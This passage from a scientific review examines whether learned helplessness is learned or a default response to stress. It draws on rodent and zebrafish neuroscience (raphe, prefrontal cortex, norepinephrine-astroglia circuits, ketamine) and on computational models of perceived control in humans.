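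Control may not be the only experience that protects. The review *Restoring Psychology's Role in Peptic Ulcer* describes experiments in which early stress made animals more prone to stomach ulcers later. A warning signal before each early stressor reduced this vulnerability, even though the animals could not control the stressors. The review also reports, based on a yoked comparison, that control over the early stressors reduced it. Prediction might therefore explain part of immunization, since the wheel experiments do not separate prediction from control.

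Nearly all the experiments on immunization used electric shock for the first experience. *Resilience in shock and swim stress models of depression* describes a method in which rats face brief, unpredictable swims and can end each one by pressing a lever that hangs in the middle of the tank. Researchers could use this method to test, without shock at either stage, whether control over one stressor immunizes against another.

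The central findings have little independent support. Maier's laboratory or its collaborators ran the drug experiments and the studies showing that protection carries across settings, extends to social defeat and lasts into adulthood. Christianson worked at Boston College and a co-author at the University of New Hampshire, but the University of Colorado approved and hosted the 2014 experiments. Maier and Christianson also co-wrote the paper on prelimbic recordings. The review *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* relies on the same studies for its account of immunization.

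Other groups have reported related evidence. The monkey and ulcer studies suggest that early control has lasting benefits in other species and other measures, though they do not test the prefrontal pathway. Brachman and co-workers found that ketamine given before stress protects animals from its effects, which supports the drug's effect but not the claim that it imitates control. The work on social rank confirms that the prelimbic cortex and the thalamus affect how hard an animal competes, but none of those animals had first learned to end a shock.

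## Evidence that passivity can also be learned

The yoked dogs of 1967 pressed their panels for about 30 shocks and then typically stopped. They may have learned that pressing was useless, or the shocks may have made them passive regardless of whether pressing worked. Shock experiments can't easily separate these explanations because the animals experience futile effort and pain together. Experiments on zebrafish larvae involve futile effort without pain, and the larvae still stop swimming when it no longer gets them anywhere.

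### Why a zebrafish stops swimming

Zebrafish larvae swim in the direction the scene around them drifts, which helps them hold their position in moving water. Experimenters can hold a larva's head still in a gel, leave its tail free and project forward-drifting stripes onto the floor below while a camera tracks the tail. In the "closed loop" condition, swimming makes the stripes slow down and reverse, as they would if the fish had moved forward. In "open loop", the stripes keep drifting forward regardless of what the fish does.

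In open loop the fish first swims harder, with large, struggling movements of the tail, then stops for tens of seconds. In 2019, Mu, Bennett and colleagues recorded most of the neurons and radial astroglia in the brains of fish as they gave up (*Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*). Astroglia are cells that contact and influence neurons but do not fire electrical signals. Failed swims excited NE-MO, a group of hindbrain neurons that release norepinephrine. In response, calcium built up in the astroglia over repeated failures until the fish stopped swimming.

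An invented example shows how a fish could distinguish persistent failure from occasional failure by adding up its failures. Suppose each failed swim adds 1 to the calcium level, a tenth of the level drains every second, and the fish stops when the level passes 6. A fish that fails once a second stops at its ninth failure. If a fish fails only once every three seconds, its level never rises above 3.7, so it keeps swimming. After a fish stops, the level falls below 1 in about 18 seconds, and the fish can try again.

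Artificially activating either the norepinephrine neurons or the astroglia also makes fish passive. Normal fish rarely pause, but fish with overactive astroglia spent more than half their time passive, according to *Frustrated Fish Give Up Thanks to Glia, Not Just Neurons*, an account by Janelia, the research institute where Mu's group worked.

This is close to what Seligman and Maier proposed in 1967, but the fish may be computing something simpler than contingency. In the invented example, the level depends only on what follows a swim, whereas contingency also depends on what happens without one. If the stripes sometimes reversed by themselves, equally often with and without a swim, the contingency would be zero, yet many swims would seem to work. If the fish kept swimming, its circuit would be detecting missing feedback, not lack of control. A yoked version of this test would show one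 fish a replay of the feedback that another fish had produced.

### From failed swims to the command to stop

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how astroglia, which cannot move the tail themselves, stop the fish. Norepinephrine has a fast effect that makes the fish swim harder. It also has a slower effect through alpha-1 receptors, which raises calcium in the astroglia and leads to the following steps:

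1. The astroglia release ATP, a molecule that cells use as fuel and also as a signal.
2. Two enzymes on the outer surface of cells, Cd39 and Cd73, convert the ATP into adenosine.
3. Adenosine acts through A2B receptors to excite neurons in the lateral medulla, called L-MO.
4. The L-MO neurons release the inhibitory transmitter GABA and suppress swimming.

The table lists the main behavioural tests. Each drug test compared 7 to 17 treated fish with 9 to 21 controls.

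| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Block alpha-1 receptors | Less passivity, same initial burst of effort |
| Block beta receptors | Weaker burst, no reliable change in passivity |
| Make astroglia pump out their calcium | Less ATP, shorter passivity |
| Release extra ATP | Fish give up sooner, but start struggling at the usual time |
| Block the receptors that ATP itself binds to | No reduction in passivity |
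| Block Cd73 | Less passivity |
| Block Cd39 while activating astroglia with light | Passivity comes later |
| Block adenosine receptors with caffeine | Less passivity, as many struggles |
| Block A2B receptors only | Less passivity |
| Block A1 or A2A receptors | No reduction in passivity |

Most of these drugs reached the whole fish and could have acted somewhere else. The calcium pump is a cleaner test because the researchers put it only in astroglia, and fish with the pump otherwise behaved like their siblings. The last link is less certain because caffeine weakened L-MO activity after a struggle but did not abolish it. Either the dose was too low or another signal also drives these neurons.

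The test with extra ATP also exposed the larvae to an unpleasant stimulus, the ultraviolet light that released the ATP from an inactive form. Even fish without the extra ATP swam hard in the light and then gave up. No fish could escape the light, so this result does not show whether they stopped because swimming failed or because the light lasted too long.

The norepinephrine neurons respond to more than failed swimming. According to *A neuron-glia circuit anticipates hypoxia to regulate organismal oxygen use*, destroying them greatly reduced the response of astroglia to low oxygen, and stimulating them for a minute changed swimming and breathing much as low oxygen does. These neurons may signal several kinds of trouble, including failed effort.

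### Ketamine and perseverance

Duque, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ketamine induces plasticity in a norepinephrine-astroglial circuit to promote behavioral perseverance*, exposed larvae briefly to ketamine, washed it out and gave them 10 to 15 trials. Each trial had one minute of rest, one minute in which swimming worked and two in which it did not. The 15 treated fish spent less of the futile period passive than 16 control fish did (p = 0.001). In a separate comparison, the effect was still present a day later.

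The treated fish swam normally when swimming worked and harder when it did not, so they still noticed the failure. Ketamine therefore made them persist without giving them the false sense of control that may explain why prefrontal stimulation protects yoked rats. While the drug was present, it overactivated the norepinephrine neurons and the astroglia. After it was gone, futile swimming excited the astroglia less than usual. In the invented example, if each failure added 0.5 instead of 1, the level would never pass 5 and the fish would not stop.

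Two days in the stress hormone hydrocortisone had the opposite effect, making fish more passive than controls when swimming was futile but not when it worked. Ketamine reversed the change. Stress can therefore make an animal give up sooner even if it has learned nothing about what its actions achieve.

Baratta and colleagues attribute ketamine's protective effect in rats to a lasting change in prelimbic neurons, which are part of the prefrontal cortex. Ketamine also makes larval zebrafish persist, though they have no prefrontal cortex. Similar behaviour after the same drug is therefore weak evidence that the same circuit is responsible.

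### Failed effort in mice

Mammals have the components of the fish circuit. Chen and colleagues cite companion work by Lefton and co-workers, in which norepinephrine weakened excitatory synapses in mice entirely through astroglia, ATP and adenosine. Duque and colleagues also recorded calcium in astrocytes, the main astroglia of mammals, in the retrosplenial cortex of eight mice hung by the tail. Calcium rose gradually while a mouse struggled, peaked as it went still and then fell.

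The timing matches that in fish, but a mouse hung by the tail can never succeed, so its astrocytes may be adding up failures, effort or time spent in distress. In fish, failure is the most likely trigger, because the same fish keeps swimming when its swims move the scene.

In *Calcium dynamics in habenular astrocytes regulate active coping within behavioral transitions*, Michel, Osypenko and colleagues (2025) held mice by the head for six minutes and recorded bouts of vigorous movement alternating with stillness. Deleting the genes for a set of calcium channels from astrocytes in the lateral habenula increased the number of active bouts and the total time spent in them (seven mice per group). A second way of blocking the astrocytes' calcium signals had a similar effect, and artificially activating the astrocytes had the opposite effect.

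Calcium in these astrocytes rose when the mice struggled but not when they ran in an open field. Struggling against a head clamp achieves nothing, unlike running, so this is some evidence that the astrocytes do not simply respond to movement. But the two situations differ in many other ways, and no mouse could free itself, so the experiment could not compare futile struggling with successful struggling. The active and passive bouts also stayed the same length throughout the session. If the mice had been learning that struggling was useless, we would expect them to struggle less and less.

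### Inescapable shock in fish

Fish also become passive after inescapable shock, but through other brain regions. The main experiment is by Andalman and co-workers (2019). According to the review *Neuromodulation and Behavioral Flexibility in Larval Zebrafish*, they gave young fish continuous mild shocks and imaged the whole brain as the fish changed from active to passive. Neurons of the ventral habenula, the fish counterpart of the mammalian lateral habenula, became active one after another as the shocks went on, while activity in the raphe fell. Using light to activate the ventral habenula or inhibit raphe serotonin neurons slowed swimming.

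The fall in raphe activity is the reverse of what Maier's group found in rats. It fits better with the experiments in which stimulating serotonin neurons made rats and mice struggle for longer. Timing may explain part of this conflict, since Andalman and co-workers measured activity in fish during the shocks, while Maier's group explains behaviour a day later. But the raphe of yoked rats is also highly active during the shocks, so a difference between the species or the shocks remains.

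The gradual recruitment of habenular neurons could reflect accumulating failures to escape or simply accumulating shock. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with fish that could end the same shocks. The same review also describes the ventral habenula's involvement when fish learn to avoid a threat they can escape, so its role is not limited to passivity.

### Two ways of giving up

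The table compares the three situations. Duque and colleagues note that the circuit for futile swimming overlaps little with the habenula and raphe, so even a single species seems to have more than one way of becoming passive.

| | Futile swimming in fish | Inescapable shock in fish | Inescapable shock in rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the animal experiences | A harmless scene that ignores its swimming | Continuous mild shock | Up to 100 strong shocks over about two hours |
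| When it is passive | Within the two-minute trial, for tens of seconds | During the shocks | In tests a day later, for two or three days |
| Main circuit | Norepinephrine neurons, astroglia, lateral medulla | Ventral habenula and raphe | Raphe, restrained by the prelimbic cortex |
| Serotonin neurons | Small part, if any | Less active | More active |

The circuits for futile swimming in fish and for shock in rats also work in opposite directions, because the first detects a lack of control and the second detects control. In the fish, a signal that swimming is failing stops the swimming, and blocking this signal keeps the fish going. In the rat, a prefrontal signal that turning the wheel works prevents passivity, and silencing the prefrontal cortex removes this protection. A brain could contain both circuits, so the findings do not contradict each other. A small animal saves energy by stopping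 a useless movement within seconds, whereas the rat's response takes far more stress to trigger and persists after the stress has ended.

The fish results support only part of the 1967 hypothesis. Zebrafish detect that swimming is failing, but they swim normally as soon as it works again. They show no sign of the lasting expectation that Seligman and Maier thought kept dogs from trying in a new place. The circuit that makes the fish stop after repeated failure is probably also innate. An oversensitive raphe could cause passivity without any evidence about the animal's own actions. The fish does use such evidence, but it may remember nothing the next day.

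Fruit-fly larvae provide some evidence that failure in one task can affect other behaviors. In *Repeated Failure in Reward Pursuit Alters Innate Drosophila Larval Behaviors*, experimenters repeatedly stopped larvae from reaching something attractive, without using shocks. The larvae gave up the pursuit, and they also crawled more slowly, avoided light less and showed a weaker preference for sugar. Of the candidate molecules tested, octopamine, the insect counterpart of norepinephrine, changed most. Tiredness could explain the slower crawling, but it does not obviously explain the weaker preference for sugar.

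Rewards are a good test of whether helplessness can be learned, because the default account concerns aversive events. According to Baratta and colleagues, the original theory predicted that food given regardless of behavior would also interfere with later learning. The young monkeys that had no control over their rewards explored less later on than monkeys that did. This fits the prediction, but control over rewards may instead have made the other monkeys bolder.

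### Learned helplessness in people

Maier and Seligman's 2016 claim is about passivity after prolonged aversive events. People could still learn to expect failure in other ways, and in a later paper with Baratta they assume that people do. They give the example of a man who thinks "I'm unlovable, I'm a loser" after his fiancée rejects him. They call this thought a mental habit because it does not change with the evidence, and recommend that a therapist help him dispute it by pointing to his past successes.

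This is a learned belief about oneself, but it differs from the one Seligman and Maier attributed to the dogs. The yoked dogs would have been right to conclude that nothing they did in the harness affected the shocks. Their mistake was to apply that conclusion in the shuttlebox. The rejected man may be wrong from the start, and according to Baratta and colleagues his belief persists because he does not check it against what happens. People also explain their failures, and Tafet and Ortiz Alonso describe how someone may see the cause as lasting or temporary, and as affecting all of life or only one area. Nothing in the raphe account corresponds to these distinctions.

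Human experiments also use milder events than rat experiments. According to *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, people later perform worse after either uncontrollable loud tones or unsolvable problems. An unsolvable problem is far less stressful than two hours of strong shock, so if it makes someone stop trying, the cause is probably what they concluded about their chances rather than the stress itself.

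### Objections to the reversal

*Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021), a commentary in a Chinese psychology journal, makes three objections to Maier and Seligman's revision. The first is that, although escapable shock activates prefrontal neurons more than inescapable shock does, nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex receives the same input in both cases. This is a fair objection, but we would expect some difference in input if the cortex learns from other regions that an act works. The objection would matter more if the difference came from something other than control, such as the movement of turning the wheel.

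The second objection is that laboratory rats have probably never learned to expect control. According to the commentary, helplessness develops when an animal loses an expectation of control, so rats that never had one can't be used to test whether helplessness is learned. But these rats do become passive after inescapable shock. If they had no expectation to lose, their passivity must have another cause. This supports Maier and Seligman's account of the rats but leaves open whether losing an expectation can also cause passivity.

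The commentary proposes giving animals prolonged escapable stress, to establish an expectation of control, and then prolonged inescapable stress, with yoked and untreated groups for comparison. This closely resembles the immunization experiments in dogs and male rats, in which earlier control protected the animals. It also made the dogs persist at a useless panel, where the commentary would lead us to expect helplessness. A longer inescapable phase might still weaken the expectation of control. To find out, an experimenter could continue the inescapable stress until the animals stopped trying, then test them several days later, when any sensitization of the raphe should have faded.

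The third objection is that people undoubtedly learn helplessness, for instance when a student fails one exam after another. This is plausible, but it is not evidence against an unlearned response to severe stress, because the student and the shocked rat may be passive for different reasons.

### What "default" can claim

The evidence that passivity is an unlearned default is strongest for rats' failure to escape on the day after prolonged, intense shock. The raphe can produce that failure even when the rat has no evidence that its actions are futile. "Default" describes this state well because a shocked rat enters it unless a signal of control prevents this.

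Passivity can be learned, as when a zebrafish keeps swimming until repeated failure stops it, or a person gives up on unsolvable problems. The original theory was wrong to claim that animals must discover futility before they become passive, but Maier and Seligman's revision would also go too far if it denied that animals can detect futility and stop because of it. It is unclear whether a rat that has received inescapable shock also stores an expectation that its acts are useless. The raphe's response is large enough to hide the effects of such an expectation for the first two days, and the expectation may explain why the yoked dogs still failed a week later.

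## Perceived control as an estimate: the formal models

Modellers can express perceived control as the probability an animal assigns to being able to change what happens. This estimate may be wrong, and it is low when the animal expects its acts to be useless. Several groups have modelled how a subject arrives at the estimate and how it affects behaviour. Most of their data come from people playing computer games, not from rats in wheel boxes, but the models show what "learned" and "default" would each have to mean.

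### Updating a belief in control

Suppose, as an invented example, that a rat receives shocks in a new place. If the situation is controllable, an act brings quick relief with probability 0.8. If it is not, relief comes with probability 0.4 whatever the rat does. The rat's prior probability that the situation is controllable is 0.2.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

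new odds of control = old odds × P(outcome if controllable) / P(outcome if uncontrollable)

A prior of 0.2 gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Relief is twice as likely with control as without it, so each success doubles the odds. Three successes raise them to 2, a probability of 0.67. A failure is a third as likely with control as without it (0.2/0.6), so it cuts the odds to a third, which in this example more than cancels one success.

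The rat in the example knows the two relief rates in advance, but a real animal has to learn them. The published models differ mainly in how they model this learning.

### Control as a prior over outcomes

Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, treat helplessness as a prior over the outcome entropy of actions, that is, over how uncertain the results of an act are. Huys and Dayan gave the approach a paper of its own in 2009, *A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control*. Entropy is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of

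−p × log2(p)

where p is the probability of each outcome. An act that always has the same result has an entropy of 0. An act that ends the shock half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. A subject that believes in control expects low entropy before it has tried anything, because it assumes that an act will do much the same thing each time.

An invented example shows how the prior matters. Suppose a subject's prior about how often an act works is a beta distribution, a standard curve for beliefs about a probability, with both parameters equal to k. A small k means the subject expects the act to work either nearly always or nearly never, while a large k means it expects the act to work about half the time. After one success, the predicted chance of another is (k + 1) / (2k + 1), which is 0.92 for k = 0.1 and 0.52 for k = 10. After one failure, the predicted chance of success is 0.08 for k = 0.1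 and 0.48 for k = 10.

Both subjects thought at first that the act had an even chance of working. The one that now believes it has control has good reason to repeat a successful act and drop a failed one, while the helpless one has little reason to do either. In *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning*, Lieder, Goodman and Huys report that a perceived lack of control in their model reproduces a similar pattern seen in patients with major depression, who are less likely to repeat a choice that brought a reward or to avoid one that brought a loss. Thinking is also more useful in their model when control is high, so a subject that expects no control has reason to put less effort into deciding.

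Huys and colleagues acknowledge that low entropy alone is not control. If every available act leads to the same outcome, each act has a perfectly predictable result, but the subject controls nothing. A rat could also control everything in its box except the shock.

### How the estimate favours reflex or choice

A belief about control can also affect how an animal chooses its actions. Pavlovian responses are reflexive reactions to a signal, such as approaching a sign of food, and animals make them even when the responses are harmful. In one classic experiment, a cup of food moved away as chicks approached it, so they had to walk away from the cup to get the food. They struggled to learn this.

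Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the brain weighs two predictors of reward. The Pavlovian predictor learns how often reward follows each cue. The instrumental predictor learns how often reward follows each action taken after each cue. The instrumental predictor can capture more patterns, but it has more to learn from the same data, so it is more likely to fit noise. The Pavlovian predictor therefore does better when actions don't affect reward, and often when the subject has little experience.

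The value of an act combines the two:

V(act) = w × Pavlovian value + (1 − w) × instrumental value

The weight w is the probability that rewards are uncontrollable. The instrumental value of an action is its own expected payoff. The Pavlovian value is the cue's average payoff for pressing a key and 0 for not pressing.

Suppose that, after a certain cue, pressing brings a reward 25 per cent of the time and holding back 75 per cent, so the average reward after the cue is 0.5. If w is 0.2, pressing is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.30 and holding back is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. If w is 0.8, pressing is worth 0.45 and holding back only 0.15. The subject has learned the same reward rates in both cases, but it tends to press when w is 0.8.

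The weight comes from a running total L, the logarithm of the odds that there is no control, with w = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). Each trial changes L as follows:

- after a reward, add log(cue's payoff rate / act's payoff rate)
- after no reward, add log((1 − cue's payoff rate) / (1 − act's payoff rate))

This is the rule from the rat example, with learned rates in place of known ones. If a cue leads to reward half the time overall but 80 per cent of the time after a particular act, each reward for that act multiplies the odds of no control by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Each missing reward multiplies them by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Rewards are four times as common as missing rewards, so the odds of no control fall over time. If the act is rewarded at the cue's average rate, the odds stay the same.

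Dorfman and Gershman tested this online. On each trial, players saw a coloured shape and either pressed the space bar or held back. Pressing earned a reward 75 per cent of the time for one shape, and holding back earned one equally often for another. A third shape, the decoy, set the degree of control. Pressing for the decoy earned a reward 50 per cent of the time under low control and 80 per cent under high control. Dorfman and Gershman measured how strongly the reflex to act influenced players by how much more accurate they were when they had to press than when they had to hold back.

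This bias was larger under low control, both when different players faced the two conditions (185 players) and when the same players faced both (129). A model that let w change with experience fitted the choices better than one that kept it fixed. But the differences in bias were small (0.31 and 0.18 in standardized units), and both only just reached significance. The analysis also excluded about 30% of the original players for inaccuracy. The high-control decoy yielded more reward, so the differences might reflect the rate of reward instead of control.

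Later evidence is mixed. Gershman, Guitart-Masip and Cavanagh (2021), in *Neural signatures of arbitration between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, found that slow, theta-band brain waves over the frontal cortex tracked the model's estimate of control. But *Transcranial direct-current stimulation enhances Pavlovian tendencies during intermittent loss of control* reports that taking control away in the middle block of a similar game reduced the Pavlovian bias. The researchers had expected an increase, based on Maier and Seligman's revised theory. A weak current over the medial frontal cortex counteracted the reduction. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* criticizes Dorfman and Gershman's estimate of control for varying a good deal even when the true degree of control stays constant.

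Rewards trigger a reflex to act, so low control makes people press too often. Punishment often triggers a reflex to hold back, and Dorfman and Gershman expect low control to strengthen that reflex too. That would link low control directly to passivity after inescapable shock, but they tested only rewards.

### Actor and spectator

Neither a reliable act nor a high payoff proves control, because an act can also go along with an outcome it does not cause. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues (2022), in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, give the example of a weather forecaster, whose statements go with rain without causing it, since both depend on earlier weather. They therefore ask how much knowing the act improves a prediction that already uses the previous state of the world:

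control = H(next state | state) − H(next state | state, act)

Here H is the entropy that remains once the subject knows the terms after the bar. The difference between the two entropies is called transfer entropy. Suppose the subject picks one of two buttons at random and the button fully determines the next picture. The next picture is uncertain by 1 bit if the subject doesn't know which button was pressed and by 0 bits if they do, so control is 1 bit. If the pictures instead follow a fixed sequence, both entropies are 0 and so is control, although a subject who knows the button can predict the next picture equally well in both cases.

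In Ligneul and colleagues' model, a subject approximates this difference by learning two sets of probabilities. The "actor" model predicts the next state from the present state and the act, and the "spectator" model predicts it from the present state alone. After each event, both models raise the probability of what happened and lower the rest. The subject then updates a running estimate of the act's influence, Ω:

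Ω ← Ω + α × (actor's probability − spectator's probability − Ω)

The probabilities are those the two models gave to what actually happened, and α sets how quickly old evidence loses its weight. A second equation turns Ω into perceived control, ω, which lies between 0 and 1:

ω = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Ω − T)))

The threshold T is the amount of evidence at which the subject considers control as likely as not, and β sets how sharply ω changes around T. To predict what comes next, the subject weights the actor model by ω and the spectator model by 1 − ω.

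The researchers tested the model on a game without rewards. Players saw a circle, square or triangle and chose between two colours. Under some hidden rules, the chosen colour mostly determined the next shape, and under others only the current shape did. The rule changed without warning. After every six or seven choices, players predicted which shape would follow a given shape if they chose each colour. Predicting a different shape for each colour implied that they thought their choice mattered.

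Across 136 people in three experiments, this model explained the predictions better than the actor model alone, and better than two models that estimated control without comparing the actor with a spectator. In the first experiment, with 50 people, it correctly predicted 72.1 per cent of their judgements about whether they had control, against 66.5 per cent for the actor model alone. But one of the two controllable rules was the only rule that let a shape repeat, and players used this as a clue. Some of their skill may have come from the clue instead of from comparing predictions, although the researchers built the clue into their models.

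Players also took longer to choose when ω was high, and those who slowed down most made the best predictions. This fits Lieder and colleagues' claim that control makes thinking worthwhile.

Brain scans of 32 players showed activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, that varied with the difference between the two models' errors. Only the medial prefrontal cortex and the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, appeared in all three analyses of control, and only at a lenient statistical threshold. Both regions were more active when actions mattered less than expected, but in male rats, the prelimbic neurons that project to the raphe are more active when the rat has control. The two findings need not conflict, since a scan averages over many cells and the human signal reflects a change in estimated control,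 not its level, but they do not show the same signal in both species.

### What shock does to the estimate

Ligneul and colleagues also gave 54 people mild electric shocks before the game. Half of them could learn which of six keys prevented the shock after each cue. The other half were their yoked partners. In the game, which involved no shocks, the yoked group had a higher threshold T and a lower average ω. They were as accurate and fast as the others, so the shift did not amount to helplessness. In the yoked group, people who had been more anxious beforehand tended to have a lower ω (r = −0.46). The other group showed no such relation.

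A higher threshold works much like a lower prior, because the log-odds of control in this model are βΩ − βT, where βΩ is the evidence and −βT is a bias present before any evidence. Ligneul and colleagues conclude that uncontrollable stress lowers the expectation of control in general.

However, the experiment had no unshocked group, so the difference might mean that uncontrollable shock raised the threshold, that controllable shock lowered it, or both. Adding an unshocked group would show which experience changed the estimate.

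People may also give up an action that works because they doubt it will keep working. Guitart-Masip, Walsh and colleagues (2023), in *Anxiety associated with perceived uncontrollable stress enhances expectations of environmental volatility*, asked 427 people about their stress during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic and had them play a game in which the best choice sometimes changed. People who felt less control over their stress learned somewhat worse, although this result was not significant after correction for the number of tests. They also abandoned a correct choice more often after a single unlucky outcome, which the researchers attribute to anxious people expecting the rules to change. A test that counts only abandoned choices might not distinguish this belief from a low expectation of control.

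### Estimating control at different ages

In *Developmental shifts in computations used to detect environmental controllability*, Raab, Foord and colleagues (2022) adapted the game for 90 people aged 8 to 25. Players chose between coloured planes that flew among three islands. One pilot flew where the plane's colour dictated, while the other kept to a fixed route regardless of colour, and players had to work out which pilot was flying. Children did well above chance, and accuracy rose with age, partly because working memory improved.

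The study compared four models of the players' answers: the spectator alone, the actor alone, the combined model that learns its probabilities from experience, and a "task set" model in which players already know both pilots' rules and only have to infer which one applies. The task set model clearly did best, describing an estimated 80.5 per cent of players. The combined model, the closest of the four to the one that had won in adults, best described only two people. But unlike a real rat, the players had been taught the rules before the game began, which put them in much the same position as the invented rat that knows its two relief rates.

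How a player explores affects what it can learn about control. On each trial, only one of the two planes could reveal who was flying. In simulations, always choosing that plane helped only the task set model, and the other models did better with random choices. Ligneul and colleagues also found in simulations that the measure of control fell to zero when a subject never varied its actions, even though the situation was controllable. Similarly, a passive animal gets no evidence that acting would work, which may be why forcing helpless dogs to make the escape response helped them.

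Players of all ages were also more accurate when they had control, and they needed better evidence to conclude that they lacked it. Raab and colleagues read this as a bias towards assuming control. This is compatible with a default of passivity, because that default concerns severe stress, which the game did not involve.

### Why a raised prior does not explain immunization

Three successes can raise a rat's belief in control from 0.2 to 0.67, but even if some of that gain lasts a week, three failures to escape inescapable shock would erase it. If the rat starts the second session with a prior of 0.6, or odds of 1.5, three failures divide the odds by 27 and leave a belief of about 0.05, lower than the 0.2 of a rat that has never controlled anything.

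A stronger prior only delays this. Without control, relief follows 40 per cent of the rat's acts, so each act multiplies the odds of control by about 0.68 on average. A rat that began with a one-in-a-million doubt that it had control would put the probability of control below 0.5 after about 36 acts. Yet rats in the immunization experiments received 100 inescapable shocks and were still protected.

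One remedy is to give the rat a separate belief about its control in each place, plus a general belief that supplies the starting value in a new place. Inescapable shock in a plastic tube would then lower the belief about the tube much more than the general belief, and the rat would enter the shuttlebox still expecting its actions to work. This explains why the rat escapes there, but not why serotonin in the raphe stayed low in the tube, where the rat's belief should have collapsed within the first few shocks.

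The threshold in the actor–spectator model does better, because later evidence does not change it. If β = 10 and Ω falls to 0 after a long run of inescapable shocks, a subject with a threshold of 0.2 has a perceived control of 0.12. If earlier control has lowered the threshold to −0.1, perceived control stays at 0.73 however many shocks follow. Such a subject would also keep trying when trying is useless, as the immunized dogs did when they kept pressing a panel that had no effect. But the model would still have to explain why one session with control moves the threshold for weeks while a later session without control does not move it back.

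Alternatively, the rat's belief may collapse in the tube, but its cortex may respond more readily to any shock. To separate these accounts, an experimenter could put a wheel that doesn't affect the shocks in the tube. If protection depends on a belief that evidence can change, a rat that turns this wheel should lose its protection sooner than a rat without one. If protection depends on a more responsive cortex, the wheel should make little difference.

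### Default and expectation as two starting values

The 1967 hypothesis corresponds to a high prior estimate of control that failures lower, while Maier and Seligman's revision corresponds to a low one that successes raise. The table shows the results of the rat's updating rule for starting values of 0.8 and 0.2.

| What the animal has learned from its acts | Belief in control, starting at 0.8 | Belief in control, starting at 0.2 |
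|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Three failures | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If a shocked animal becomes passive whenever its belief that it has control is below 0.5, both starting values fit the yoked experiments. Their predictions differ only for an animal that is shocked but learns nothing from its actions.

The muscimol experiment comes closest to this case, if the drug stops the rat from comparing probabilities, and its result fits the low starting value. The experiment on dogs paralysed with curare is a weaker example, because a dog might learn from movements it only attempts.

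But animals that have never been shocked have also learned nothing about shock, and they escape well. So a low prior on control cannot impair escape in general, and must do so only after prolonged shock. The invented model of the raphe allows this if the belief in control sets C, the inhibition from the cortex. In an unshocked rat the excitation D is small, so a low C does not impair escape.

Two findings do not fit either starting value. The drug that activated the raphe made rats passive without any shock, so it must act at a later stage than the belief. Passivity also fades within about two days, whereas a belief updated by Bayes' rule does not change until new evidence arrives. A learner that expects circumstances to change would let its belief drift back to its starting value, but the same drift should erase the benefit of earlier control, which lasted 56 days in rats. The model therefore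 needs two separate variables, a belief about control and a state of the raphe that stress changes and that recovers over time.

### One estimate or many

A general estimate would carry over from one task to another. In Ligneul and colleagues' experiment, shocks changed how people judged control over coloured shapes, though the two tasks had little in common. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour across gain and loss* provides more direct evidence. The study gave people two tasks in which a costly act might prevent a bad outcome, and estimated each person's prior belief that acting would succeed. As predicted, this belief was similar across the two tasks and on two occasions, and people with a stronger belief reported more positive feelings. But both tasks involved avoiding something bad, so the result does not show that the same belief governs the pursuit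 of rewards.

Other findings require a more local estimate. Players in the actor–spectator games revised their estimates within a few trials of a rule change, which a single slow-moving outlook could not do. *Outcome unpredictability affects outcome-specific motivation to learn* (Hartanto, Livesey and colleagues, 2021) reports that experiencing an unpredictable outcome affects how motivated people are to learn about that outcome in a later task. The study concerned prediction, not control, but beliefs about control could be tied to particular outcomes in the same way.

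A single number also cannot represent who has control. When a person's choices have no effect, either nobody has control or someone else does, and the sensible response differs. In *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting*, 103 people played in pairs. Only one player's choices affected the outcome at any time, and control switched between the two players every 20 to 30 trials. Participants had to infer who had control from both players' choices.

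*Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* describes a model with both a controllability specific to each context and a generalized one. In one simulation, after a red cue, the animal escapes shock 20 per cent of the time whatever it does. After a black cue, it has the same chance of escape, but only if it pulls a chain. The simulated animal comes to choose its actions deliberately after the black cue and to react more reflexively after the red one.

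Such a hierarchy fits the rat data better than either extreme. Estimates tied only to places can't easily explain why protection carries over from shock to social defeat, while a single general estimate would have fallen during the 100 inescapable shocks and left the rats passive. It is still unclear how much an experience in one place should change the general estimate, partly because, as *Sense of control buffers against stress* points out, these tasks have mostly compared full control with none. Testing intermediate degrees of control in tasks of varying similarity would show how far a change in one estimate spreads to the others.

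## Whether people have the same mechanism, and whether they want control

The actor–spectator games measured how well people judge their control, but no shock or noise depended on those judgments. To find out whether control protects people as it protects male rats, researchers have compared how people respond to stressors they can end and stressors they cannot, mostly mild shocks and loud sounds. Control changes how the human brain responds to a stressor, and the prefrontal cortex is often involved, but none of these experiments shows that control works by quieting the raphe.

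### Ending a shock in the scanner

Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, built a close human version of the wheel task. Participants watched two circles drift around a screen while a scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Each of the 25 times the circles touched, the participant received a mild shock to the fingers and heard a loud buzzer. Half the participants could stop both by pressing a button that turned a virtual wheel, and the number of presses needed rose from one to twelve as they succeeded. Their yoked partners received shocks of the same length and saw the wheel turn by itself. The researchers analysed 122 people aged 18 to 30.

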